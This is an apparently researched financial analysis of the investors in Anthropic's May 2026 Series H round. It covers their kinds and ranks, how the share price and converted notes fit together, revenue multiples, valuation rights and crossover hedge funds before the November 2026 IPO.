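# The investors in Anthropic's May 2026 Series H round and what their mix signalled before the IPO

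## The round and the kinds of investor in it

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors in its Series H round, which valued the company at $965 billion. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round, and Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, GIC, ICONIQ and XN co-led it. Anthropic expected to spend the money on safety and interpretability research, more computing capacity, and its products and partnerships (Anthropic, 2026).

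The valuation put Anthropic ahead of its rival OpenAI, which investors had valued at $852 billion in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). Anthropic took the first formal step towards a stock market listing four days after the announcement, and listed in November. The Series H buyers were therefore the last large group to invest while the company was private, so people who could not buy had some reason to study who they were.

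### How a late private round works

A private company raises money in rounds, conventionally lettered from Series A onwards. In each round, it creates new shares and sells them to investors it has chosen, on negotiated terms. By Series H, a company is usually large, and it raises far more than early-stage venture funds could supply. The investors normally receive preferred stock, which carries extra rights, such as being paid before common shareholders if the company is sold. These shares ordinarily convert into common stock when the company lists.

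The $965 billion figure is a post-money valuation, meaning the price of one new share multiplied by all the shares, including those just sold. If all $65 billion had gone in at that one price, it would have bought 65/965 of the company, or about 6.7%. The other 93% or so was not sold in the round but was valued at the price the buyers paid, so it matters who they were and how they settled on that price.

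In an IPO (initial public offering), a company sells shares to the public for the first time, after which anyone can trade them on an exchange. Before an IPO in the United States, the company must file a registration document with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This document, Form S-1, describes the company's finances, risks and ownership. Investors in a private round may see much of this information earlier, in confidence, while everyone else has to wait for the S-1.

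Investors in a private round can be leads, co-leads or participants. A lead negotiates the price and terms with the company, examines its books and usually invests one of the larger sums. Co-leads share some of that work or prestige, and participants accept terms that others have agreed. These labels have no legal definition, and people use them loosely. For example, Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO* describes Coatue as co-leading Anthropic's previous round, while Anthropic had named Coatue as one of two leads.

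The number of leads and co-leads has also grown. Anthropic named three for a $13 billion round in September 2025, seven for $30 billion in February 2026 and ten for $65 billion in May. That is one for every $4.3 billion in each of the earlier rounds and one for every $6.5 billion in Series H, or every $5 billion excluding the $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed. A co-lead's title in May 2026 may therefore reflect how much the investor put in more than any part it played in the negotiations.

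### Why raise privately with an IPO in view

Nolan reported that Anthropic was already quietly preparing to go public when it closed Series H. Why didn't it wait and sell the shares to the public instead?

One reason is that the proceeds of the IPO arrived almost six months after Series H, and a company growing that fast could lose a lot of customers in that time if it was short of computing capacity. Anthropic had told Fortune, the magazine Nolan writes for, that demand for Claude had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. It had then signed for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. Nolan also cited a reported agreement with Elon Musk's xAI at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, running to May 2029.

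A company also cannot be sure when its IPO will happen, or whether it will happen at all, because the SEC has to finish its review and investors have to be willing to buy. When Anthropic submitted its draft papers on 1 June, it said only that they gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions and other factors. That option was worth more because Anthropic had enough money to delay the IPO if the market was weak in the autumn. By 30 June, according to the S-1 figures that Institutional Investor reported, it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding.

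A private round also lets the company choose its buyers. It can favour investors who are likely to keep their shares, or to buy more at the listing, or who can offer something else, such as memory chips. In an IPO, the banks running the sale spread the shares over many funds and individuals. A private round also gives the company a recent price to point to. But if public buyers later pay much more, the company will have sold 6.7% of itself too cheaply, and if they pay less, the recent price will be an embarrassment. Of these reasons, Anthropic gave only the demand for computing and research money in its announcement. The others are inferences from how companies in its position usually behave.

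### The investors Anthropic named

The table sorts every investor in Anthropic's own list by kind and by rank. F marks investors that were also on the Series F list of September 2025, and G marks those on the Series G list of February 2026. "New" marks investors on neither earlier list.

| Kind of investor | Leads | Co-leads | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture or growth fund | Altimeter (F, G), Dragoneer (G), Greenoaks (G), Sequoia (G) | ICONIQ (F, G) | AMP PBC (G), DST Global (new), General Catalyst (F, G), Insight Partners (F, G), Lightspeed (F, G), NTTVC (new) |
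| Hedge fund or trading firm | None | Coatue (F, G), D1 Capital (F, G), XN (F, G) | D.E. Shaw Ventures (G), Jane Street (F, G), NX1 Capital (G), Situational Awareness (new) |
| Mutual fund manager | None | Capital Group (new) | Baillie Gifford (F, G), Fidelity (F, G), T. Rowe Price Associates (F), T. Rowe Price Investment Management (F) |
| Sovereign investor | None | GIC (F, G) | MGX (G), Temasek (G) |
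| Infrastructure or private equity manager | None | None | Blackstone (F, G), Brookfield (new) |
| Supplier | None | None | Micron (new), Samsung (new), SK hynix (new) |
| Hyperscaler | None | None | Amazon (earlier commitment), others unnamed |

Some press reports called Insight Partners a co-lead, but Anthropic listed it among the "significant investors", its phrase for participants. Anthropic gave no rank to the suppliers or the hyperscalers (the largest cloud computing companies), and they are in the last column because no other column fits them better.

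Several of these placements are judgement calls. Venture and growth funds mostly buy stakes in private companies, early or late, while hedge funds manage money for wealthy and institutional clients, mostly trade listed securities, and can borrow and bet on falling prices. But the two kinds of fund have been converging for years. PE Insights' *Philippe Laffont's $70bn Coatue pivots to launch AI crossover fund* describes a Coatue fund meant to hold both listed and late-stage private companies, with about a fifth of its capital in the private ones. Altimeter and Dragoneer also own listed shares, and a stricter classification could move them to the hedge fund row, which would give hedge funds two of the four leads. Jane Street is a trading firm that trades with its own money.

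The less familiar investors differ widely. XN is a New York hedge fund manager that Gaurav Kapadia founded in 2018, according to the data firm Preqin. Conversations with Tyler's *Gaurav Kapadia on New York City, Investing, and Contemporary Art* describes its style as long-term bets on a few companies. NX1 Capital is a long-short fund, which bets on some shares rising and others falling. Hedgeweek's *Ex-Coatue stock picker raises $2.5bn for NX1 Capital debut* (2026) reported that NX1's founder, Daniel Senft, used to pick stocks at Coatue and started trading in January 2026 with $2.5 billion. NTTVC is an independent venture firm formed with the Japanese telecoms group NTT.

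AMP PBC does not fit well in any row. Anjney Midha, until then a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, set it up to "provide compute and capital to frontier AI teams", as quoted in Roof's *Andreessen Horowitz General Partner Midha to Establish Compute Firm*. AMP PBC says it was founded in January 2026 and reports $1.3 billion in private commitments since then. Anthropic named it as a significant investor on 12 February, alongside the equally young NX1. Anthropic evidently did not reserve that description for investors with a long record or a balance sheet like Fidelity's.

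Situational Awareness is an AI-focused hedge fund that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner launched in 2024. It had grown to more than $20 billion by the time of the round, with Anthropic among its largest positions, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Barchart summarised. Jane Street, another investor in the round, is also an investor in the fund, according to the same report.

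Other ties are to Anthropic itself. Midha had put personal money into the company early, as Roof noted. Aschenbrenner was engaged to the chief of staff to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that the wedding came days after the fund had nearly collapsed in July. None of this suggests anything improper, but it does mean that the 32 named investors did not all form their opinions independently.

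### Who was new and who had moved up

Series H can be compared with Series F and Series G because Anthropic published the same kind of investor list for each. On 2 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $13 billion Series F at a valuation of $183 billion. ICONIQ led the round with Fidelity and Lightspeed as co-leads, and Anthropic named 19 other investors. On 12 February 2026, it announced a $30 billion Series G at a valuation of $380 billion. GIC and Coatue led that round, and D.E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led. By Series H, fifteen weeks later, the valuation was about two and a half times as high.

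Excluding the suppliers and the hyperscalers, Series H has 28 named investors, counting the two T. Rowe Price firms separately. Of these, 23 had been on one or both of the earlier lists. Only Capital Group, Brookfield, DST Global, NTTVC and Situational Awareness had been on neither. The announcement therefore mostly showed continued Wall Street interest in Anthropic, which dated from the previous September at the latest.

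The investors' ranks did change. All four leads had moved up since February. Altimeter, Greenoaks and Sequoia had been participants, and Dragoneer had been a co-lead. D1 and XN rose from participant to co-lead. GIC and Coatue dropped from lead to co-lead, and MGX and D.E. Shaw Ventures from co-lead to participant. Growth funds took over the top rank, while sovereign investors went from holding two of the seven lead and co-lead places in Series G to one of ten in Series H. The two in Series G were GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and MGX, which The Decoder's *Anthropic raises $30 billion, pushing valuation to $380 billion* describes as an Abu Dhabi technology investment fund.

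GIC's lower rank in May does not necessarily mean it was less enthusiastic about Anthropic. GIC (2026) had presented its lead in February as part of a "lifecycle" approach, in which it builds on an earlier investment in the same company, and co-leading the May round is consistent with that. The ranks alone don't show whether GIC put in less money than in February, or put in more in a round where other investors also wrote bigger cheques.

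The changes among mutual fund managers, which invest savers' money mostly in listed shares, were mixed. Capital Group's arrival is the most striking entry on the list because it joined as a co-lead. The two T. Rowe Price firms returned after being absent from the February list. But BlackRock, Morgan Stanley Investment Management and Sands Capital, all named in February, were absent from the May list, and Fidelity, which co-led Series F, had been an ordinary participant since then.

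Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which make the memory chips that AI data centres need in very large quantities, were new investors, but suppliers had invested in Anthropic before. Series G had included part of an investment that Nvidia, whose processors Anthropic uses, had promised earlier, along with money from Microsoft, which sells Claude through its cloud. Among the infrastructure investors, Blackstone was already a backer and Brookfield joined in Series H.

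Sixteen investors on the Series G list are missing from the Series H list, including Founders Fund, which co-led the Series G in February. Their absence doesn't show what they thought of the price, because a missing firm may have declined to buy, asked for shares and got none, or bought too few to be named. Anthropic's lists are also incomplete. Institutional Investor counts Tiger Global among the hedge funds in Series G, but Anthropic did not name it. The same article cites a Crunchbase tally of 148 investors across roughly 20 financing rounds.

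### From the round to the listing

The steps that followed came in this order:

- **28 May 2026:** Anthropic announces Series H.
- **1 June:** It confidentially submits a draft S-1. The SEC can now review the papers, but the public cannot read them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) puts a listing as early as the autumn.
- **26 October:** Anthropic files the S-1 publicly and chooses the Nasdaq exchange and the symbol ANT, with the price and the number of shares still blank.
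- **18 November:** Anthropic prices the IPO at $83 a share, on the day the SEC declares the registration effective.
- **19 November:** Trading begins. Anthropic has raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares close 17% above the IPO price, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported.

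For almost five months, from the draft filing to the public one, outsiders knew that an IPO was probably coming but had very little to judge it by. The shares had no public market, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In May, Anthropic had published only one significant financial figure, a run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion. The S-1 later showed revenue of $11.6 billion for the three months to the end of June, or $46.4 billion annualized, which was close to the May figure.

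Institutional Investor reported from the same filing that Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion for 2025 and another of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. An outsider could not have guessed either figure from the May announcement. Most of that cannot have been money spent, since the filing shows that Anthropic still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised.

The investor list was thus one of the few pieces of evidence outsiders had about the coming IPO. Press reports had covered the preparations before the round closed, and Anthropic's own notice followed within days, so the list could add little about whether an IPO was coming. It was still unclear whether public buyers would accept a price near $965 billion, which holders would keep their shares once they were free to sell, and whether any of them had gained a say in how Anthropic was run.

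The hopeful view of the price relies on certification, the idea that an investor who has seen the books and still buys signals to outsiders that the price is fair. Investors like Fidelity and GIC make this view appealing, but Anthropic disclosed an amount for only one of the 32 named investors, Amazon's $5 billion, so outsiders could not tell large investments from token ones. The 23 repeat investors' purchases are mixed evidence that the price was fair. These investors had followed the company for longer than any newcomer and chose to buy again at more than twice the February price, but they presumably still owned shares from earlier rounds, which would be worth more on paper if the new price was high.

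## How the share price was set and how much new money came in

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that by 21 April 2026, less than ten weeks after Series G, Anthropic had received offers from investors at a valuation of more than $800 billion, over twice its Series G valuation. The word "offers" suggests that investors approached the company first.

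Anthropic then looked into raising a large sum for computing capacity, and Quartz reported that outside investors wanted to buy far more stock than the company planned to sell. At least one institution willing to invest up to $5 billion could not get a meeting with Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer. Quartz did not name the institution, and such a story helps a company that is about to go public, but the way the round grew in its last week supports the account.

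On 23 May, *Anthropic To Close $30Bn Funding Round Next Week* (Ranasinghe, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the round might top $30 billion at a valuation above $900 billion. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, or $900 billion without the new money. If the earlier valuation also excluded new money, the price had barely moved, while the amount raised had grown from over $30 billion to $65 billion (or to $50 billion, if the earlier report left out what the hyperscalers had already committed). Anthropic seems to have met the extra demand mostly by selling more shares rather than by raising the price.

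### What the leads put in

Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia each invested over $2 billion, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Sequoia declined to comment and the other three did not respond. At the Series H price, $2 billion bought about 3.4 million shares, or 0.2% of the company.

If each of the four leads invested the reported minimum of $2 billion, together they supplied $8 billion, only 16% of the $50 billion that did not come from the hyperscalers. If the other 27 named investors (six co-leads, 18 participants and three memory chip makers) had supplied all the rest, they would have averaged almost $1.6 billion each, not far below that minimum. Either the leads invested well over $2 billion, or some lower-ranked investors put in as much as the leads or more, or a good deal of the money came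 from investors Anthropic did not name. The list of leads is therefore weak evidence of where most of the money came from.

Founders Fund may be one of the unnamed investors. According to Ranasinghe, both it and General Catalyst planned to take part, but only General Catalyst appears on Anthropic's list.

### The $15 billion of earlier commitments

Anthropic attributed $5 billion of the hyperscalers' $15 billion to Amazon, and Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, identified this as the investment Amazon had announced in April. The other $10 billion most likely came from Google, which committed that amount in cash on 24 April and another $30 billion if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026). But when the round closed, Bloomberg reported that Google had contributed "several billion dollars" under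 an earlier commitment. That would be an odd description of $10 billion, so another cloud company may have supplied part of it.

Amazon's second-quarter accounts show a $10 billion investment in non-voting Anthropic preferred shares, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That is twice the amount Anthropic attributed to Amazon in the round. The extra $5 billion may be a first instalment of the further $20 billion that Amazon said in April it might invest over time, but this is a guess. Reports of Google's investment describe it as cash without saying whether Google received shares or a convertible note (a loan that turns into shares on agreed terms).

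Amazon and Google had agreed to a much lower price than the other Series H buyers. Amazon's April deal and Google's deal both valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) notes that this was the valuation used in February. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private company shares, lists a price of $259.14 a share in February and $589.01 in May. An investment of $15 billion would buy about 58 million shares at the February price, but only about 25 million at the May price. The 58 million shares would be worth $34 billion at the May price.

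The two cloud companies had business reasons to invest, and Anthropic had its own for giving them good terms, so their $15 billion is not evidence that anybody thought Anthropic was worth $965 billion. The evidence for that price is the other $50 billion, which bought about 5% of the company.

### Why Forge lists only $41.29 billion

Forge records a "Series H-1" of $41.29 billion, which looks at first as if a third of the round were missing. But H-1 is one of four lines that Forge lists for 28 May:

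| Line | Shares | Price per share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1 | 70.1 million | $589.01 | $41.29 billion |
| H-2 | 30.9 million | $589.01 | $18.20 billion |
| H-3 | 92.8 million | $20.93 | $1.94 billion |
| H-4 | 70.7 million | $50.48 | $3.57 billion |
| Total | 264.4 million | | $65.00 billion |

The total matches Anthropic's $65 billion to within half a million dollars. Forge's lines for Series F and Series G match the announced $13 billion and $30 billion just as closely. (Series E is an exception: its two lines for March 2025 add up to $4.5 billion, and Anthropic had announced $3.5 billion.)

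The H-3 and H-4 shares are almost certainly old convertible notes that turned into stock at prices fixed years earlier, since nobody could have negotiated a price of $20.93 in May 2026. The notes were probably Amazon's. Forge shows Amazon buying shares at $50.48 in November 2024. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its remaining Anthropic notes at about $42.2 billion, according to *Amazon’s Anthropic Stake Skyrockets As the AI Startup Heads for an IPO* (2026). At February's price of $259.14, the 163.4 million H-3 and H-4 shares would have been worth $42.3 billion. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that some of its notes had already become preferred stock around the time of Series G.

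If this is right, more than 60% of the shares in the round went to a holder that had paid $5.5 billion for them, mostly or entirely before 2026. Those shares were worth $96 billion at the May price.

The notes also explain most of the $80.7 billion half-year loss in the S-1. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows an $80.7 billion half-year loss* (Mark, 2026) attributes $72 billion of it to revaluing convertible notes. As the share price rose, the stock Anthropic owed its noteholders gained value, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost even though no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the notes as "already de facto converted" and calculates that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the same six months.

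If the hyperscalers bought at February's price of $259.14, Forge's list should have a line at that price, but it doesn't. Its two lines at $589.01 add up to $59.5 billion, $9.5 billion more than the $50 billion of fresh money. The totals would match if Anthropic had counted the $5.5 billion of converted notes towards the hyperscalers' $15 billion and sold them the remaining $9.5 billion at $589.01. But that would contradict what Anthropic said in April about the valuation.

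The April shares may instead lie outside Forge's four lines. Forge's total for all of Anthropic's funding is $118.15 billion, about $23 billion less than the S-1 figure, so it is missing something, though the S-1 figure may include loans. Amazon's accounts are better evidence. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a second-quarter gain of about $50.5 billion on Amazon's Anthropic preferred stock, which Amazon attributed to the prices in Anthropic's financings. Amazon had held $32 billion of that stock in March, and repricing it from $259.14 to $589.01 would yield about $40.7 billion, leaving $9.8 billion to explain. Shares bought in the spring at $589.01 would have added nothing. Shares bought at $259.14 would have added $6.4 billion if Amazon spent $5 billion and $12.7 billion if it spent $10 billion. The remainder matches neither amount, and the conversion of the notes may have affected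 it, but it is hard to explain unless Amazon bought at least some shares below the Series H price.

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic redacted several conversion prices in the contracts filed with the S-1, so those contracts may not settle the matter either. New money at $589.01 a share therefore came to between $50 billion and $59.5 billion. The lower figure is safer because it follows from Anthropic's announcement.

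### What buyers paid for each dollar of revenue

Dividing the $965 billion valuation by the $589.01 share price gives about 1.64 billion shares, before the stock split that preceded the IPO. The same calculation for Series G in February gives 1.47 billion. The count rose by about 172 million shares, although Forge lists 264 million in Series H. Unless Anthropic cancelled many shares between the rounds, the February count must have included at least 92 million shares that Anthropic had not yet issued. Both valuations therefore look fully diluted, meaning that they include the shares that notes, options and staff awards will eventually become.

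Investors often compare fast-growing companies by dividing valuation by run-rate revenue. The revenue figures below come from *Anthropic*, a research note by Rolfes (2026) for the data firm PitchBook.

| Deal | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Series G, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
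| Amazon and Google in Anthropic, April 2026 | $350 billion, before new money | $30 billion | 12 |
| Anthropic Series H, May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |

By this measure, the Series H buyers got a better deal than the Series G buyers, because run-rate revenue had more than tripled since February and outgrown the valuation. The jump from $380 billion looks much less extreme beside that revenue growth. The measure also shows how favourable the April terms were for Amazon and Google.

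A run rate is based on the assumption that a good recent month will repeat, and Rolfes warned that Anthropic was likely to book only $35 billion to $44 billion in 2026, for a multiple of 22 to 28. That estimate now looks too low. Mark puts first-half revenue at $16.3 billion and Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, for a total of $33.1 billion by the end of September. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, and the Series H buyers will have paid a little over 19 times that.

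Either Anthropic or OpenAI can come out cheaper, depending on which sales are counted. The table suggests Anthropic was cheaper, but its figures for the two companies aren't directly comparable. OpenAI closed its round about two months earlier, and Anthropic's run rate rose by more than half between April and late May alone. Rolfes also had to use a range for OpenAI that mixes past revenue with a forward estimate. The definition of revenue matters even more. When a cloud company resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the end customer spends, including the part the cloud company keeps. Rolfes estimated that without that part, and without sales to Amazon and Google themselves, Anthropic's revenue might be $25 billion to $35 billion, which would put its multiple at 28 to 39, level with OpenAI's or above it. But Rolfes made no such deductions from OpenAI's revenue, although Amazon is also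 an investor in OpenAI, along with Nvidia and SoftBank, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding*.

Rolfes also worked backwards from the price to the business that would justify it. If investors want a 12% annual return and expect cash flow to grow by 3% a year after 2030, $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030 would make Anthropic worth about 135 / (0.12 − 0.03), or $1,500 billion, that year. Discounted at 12% a year back to 2026, that is about $953 billion, close to the Series H valuation. Rolfes thought this would take revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, at least seven times the mid-2026 rate, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. No software company of Anthropic's size has grown that fast for that long. In Rolfes's base case, Anthropic was worth $550 billion to $875 billion. Only the optimistic case, at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion,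 was above the Series H valuation.

### Whether the headline figure overstated the company's worth

A post-money valuation prices every share the same as the newest ones. This can overstate a company's value because the newest shares often carry rights that older ones lack. A buyer will pay more for a share with strong protection against losses, and the valuation applies that higher price even to shares without the protection.

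Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev measured the effect in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They read the legal filings that set out the rights of each class of share at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They used an option-pricing model to find the total company value at which the newest shares would be worth what buyers had paid. The reported valuations were on average 48% higher than the model's values, and at 14 companies they were more than twice as high. By this method, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

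If Anthropic's valuation had been 48% too high, the company would have been worth about $652 billion. But the rights that produced Gornall and Strebulaev's result seem mostly absent here. In 30% of the companies they studied, the newest investors had the right to be repaid before all others. Forge lists all of Anthropic's preferred shares as ranking equally. The holder of a Series H share can get the purchase price back if the company is sold, or convert the share into one common share, but not both.

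Even this ordinary protection has some value. If somebody had bought Anthropic for $482.5 billion, half the Series H valuation, holders of the 101 million shares sold at $589.01 would have taken back their $59.5 billion, leaving about $275 for each of the other shares. Without the protection, every share would have been worth about $295. The protection would therefore have made a Series H share worth more than twice as much as any other, while reducing what the other holders received by only about 7%.

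A sale like that was very unlikely because hardly any company could have afforded Anthropic. The investors also expected an IPO within months, which would normally end the protection, so they had little reason to pay much extra for it.

Two other rights in the study would have mattered more with an IPO so close. About 15% of the companies had guaranteed their newest investors a minimum return at the IPO, and 24% had let them block an IPO below a certain price. Forge's page has no entry for either right, so the Series H investors could have had them. But Anthropic was turning buyers away, and companies usually grant such terms to persuade reluctant buyers to accept a high headline price.

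The excess demand suggests that Anthropic could have charged more in May, at least for a few per cent of its shares. It is weaker evidence of what the whole company was worth, because investors who expect to resell at a higher price after an IPO will want to buy shares at a $965 billion valuation whether or not they believe Anthropic can reach $345 billion of revenue by 2030.

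## Hedge funds and growth investors

Hedge funds and growth funds took all four lead places and four of the six co-lead places in the Series H round. Of all the buyers, they are the easiest to suspect of buying only to resell after the IPO. People in finance often call such firms crossover funds, meaning that they buy shares in private companies and also trade listed ones. The label fits Altimeter, Coatue, D1 and XN well and Dragoneer in part, but it fits Greenoaks, Sequoia and ICONIQ badly.

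### How a crossover fund makes money from a late round

A crossover fund first buys shares from a company at a negotiated price, after a confidential review of its accounts and forecasts. Tech Jacks Solutions reported that Anthropic internally projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, up from $4.8 billion in the first quarter, and presented the projection as part of the financial case for the lead investors' investment. The S-1 later showed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, slightly above the projection.

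The fund then gets to know the company as an owner, often after watching it from outside. Coatue's team began monitoring Anthropic in early 2023, more than two years before it first bought, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake*. American law forbids trading listed shares on important information that the public lacks, so a fund can't freely trade on what it learned privately. But it still understands the business better than an investor who is new to the company and reading the S-1.

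When the IPO comes, a fund that invested in May asks for more shares, but if demand is high, most buyers get fewer than they want. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that hedge funds that missed the Anthropic IPO paid $111.50 a share when trading opened, 34% more than the IPO price of $83. A fund that had bought in May already held shares, however many the banks allotted it in the IPO.

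After that, the fund can hold, add or sell, though a lock-up agreement normally stops existing holders from selling for a set time after an IPO. The Series H buyers could not have known how long theirs would last. Months after they invested, Anthropic was still considering longer lock-ups than usual and a plan to let holders sell some stock in the IPO itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*.

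The firm that manages the fund earns a yearly fee on the money it looks after and a share of the profits. FINTRX's *XN LP* describes XN as typically charging both, without giving rates. The traditional rates are 2% a year and 20% of profits, though large clients often pay less. Suppose a manager charged those rates on $2 billion of Series H shares. At the IPO price Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or a little under $1.4 trillion without the new money, so the shares had gained roughly 40% in just under six months. The fund would have made about $800 million, and the manager's share would be $160 million, though it might not receive this until the fund sold. The yearly fee would have brought in about $20 million more over those six months.

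Clients of a venture fund usually commit their money for about ten years, while clients of a hedge fund can often withdraw every quarter or every year. If many leave at once, the hedge fund has to sell listed shares to pay them, because it can't sell private shares quickly, and the private shares become a larger part of what remains. Managers limit this risk by capping the private portion, keeping private stakes in a separate pool that clients can't leave early, or raising a separate fund with a longer life. The risk is also smaller when an IPO is close, which is one reason hedge funds like late rounds.

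The nearness of an IPO also helps explain why these investors accept smaller returns than early investors. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) calculates that those who bought Anthropic shares in March 2025, at a valuation of $61.5 billion, had made about 15 times their money by the IPO. A 40% gain is far smaller, but Anthropic is one of the great successes of venture investing, and most early bets do far worse. Even Anthropic looked risky in April 2024, when a memo at the venture firm Bessemer warned that its investors could lose some or all of their money if the company missed its targets, according to Dina. A shorter wait also raises the annual return. A venture fund that makes ten times its money over ten years earns about 26% a year, less than a late buyer who makes 40% in six months.

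### Which leads and co-leads fit the label

The table gives the date of each firm's first purchase on record. Any of these firms may have bought shares earlier without Anthropic naming it.

| Firm | Money it manages | Listed shares | First Anthropic purchase | Known of its stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter (lead) | $18.8 billion | About $6.6 billion | September 2025 | Over $2 billion bought in May |
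| Dragoneer (lead) | Over $30 billion | $3.0 billion | February 2026 | Over $2 billion bought in May |
| Greenoaks (lead) | $12.6 billion | Not its main business | February 2026 | Over $2 billion bought in May |
| Sequoia (lead) | About $7 billion in its newest late-stage fund | Not its main business | February 2026 | Over $2 billion bought in May |
| Coatue | About $70 billion | A main business | September 2025 | Cost $4.75 billion; worth about $10.5 billion just before the IPO |
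| D1 | About $60 billion | A main business | March 2025 | Under 5% of Anthropic |
| ICONIQ | Wealthy families' money and growth funds | Held for clients | September 2025 | Under 5% of Anthropic |
| XN | $4.5 billion in October 2025 | $3.4 billion | September 2025 | Over $5 billion |

Of the four leads, Altimeter comes closest to a typical crossover fund. Brad Gerstner started it in 2008 with less than $3 million from friends and family, according to Insider Monkey's *Hedge Fund* profile. 9AT's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP*, which draws on SEC filings, lists 60 private funds, including one named Altimeter Crossover and others with "growth" or "venture" in their names. HoldingsIntel's *Altimeter Capital Management, LP* lists 18 holdings at the end of 2025, with Nvidia and Meta making up 41% of their value. Altimeter also still owned shares in Snowflake, a data company it had backed before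 its September 2020 IPO, though it may have sold many of its original shares by then.

Dragoneer is designed as a crossover fund. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2025) reported that it had a $12 billion evergreen fund, which has no end date and can invest in both private and public companies. But listed shares made up only about a tenth of what Dragoneer managed. Their value fell by 34.5% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blarkad's *Dragoneer Investment Group, LLC*, because of sales, falling prices or both. Dragoneer had also just raised a $4.3 billion venture fund, which Axios expected to hold around 15 companies. That is an average of less than $300 million per company, so most of the $2 billion for Anthropic probably came from the evergreen fund or from money raised specially for the deal.

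Greenoaks is better described as a growth investor that makes a few very large bets. Neil Mehta left the hedge fund D.E. Shaw to start it, and in 2012 put 40% of its first fund into Coupang, a South Korean online retailer. That investment returned about $8 billion, according to Colossus. Mehta backed Coupang through its IPO in 2021 and kept a seat on its board, as Insider Monkey noted. A board seat would hinder a trader, because directors often have information that stops them from selling. Greenoaks has 50 investment vehicles, and about three-quarters of the money comes from outside the United States, according to AUM13F's *Greenoaks Capital Partners LLC*.

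Sequoia is one of the oldest and best-known venture capital firms. It keeps some shares after companies list, but not to the extent that it should be called a crossover fund. It also came to Anthropic late. Its former head, Roelof Botha, had avoided the company and warned against putting too much venture money into a few highly valued startups. Sequoia first invested after Botha's removal in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *New Sequoia leadership greenlights first Anthropic investment amid $25 billion raise*. In April 2026 the new leaders raised about $7 billion for late-stage deals, roughly double the firm's previous late-stage fund, Bloomberg Law's *Sequoia’s New Leaders Raise About $7 Billion for Biggest Bets* (2026) reported. If all of Sequoia's Series H money came from the new fund, Anthropic took up more than a quarter of it within six weeks.

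Coatue, Philippe Laffont's hedge fund, invested $250 million in September 2025, $2.5 billion in February and $2 billion in May. The May investment was about as large as the reported minimum for leads, so being named a lead evidently depended on more than the amount invested. At the May price, Coatue's February shares were worth $5.7 billion, $3.2 billion more than it had paid. Some of Coatue's money comes from wealthy individuals, and Anthropic is the largest holding in one of the funds it offers them, according to Hedgeweek.

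Dan Sundheim's D1 runs separate portfolios of public and private investments and reports a return for each. Of the eight firms, it had been an Anthropic investor the longest, having joined the $61.5 billion round of March 2025, as Hedgeweek's *Anthropic IPO lifts XN, D1 and Coatue* noted. D1 has not published a figure for its stake that can be compared with Coatue's, but the stake must be below 5%, because the S-1 shows that no hedge fund or venture firm held that much, according to Institutional Investor.

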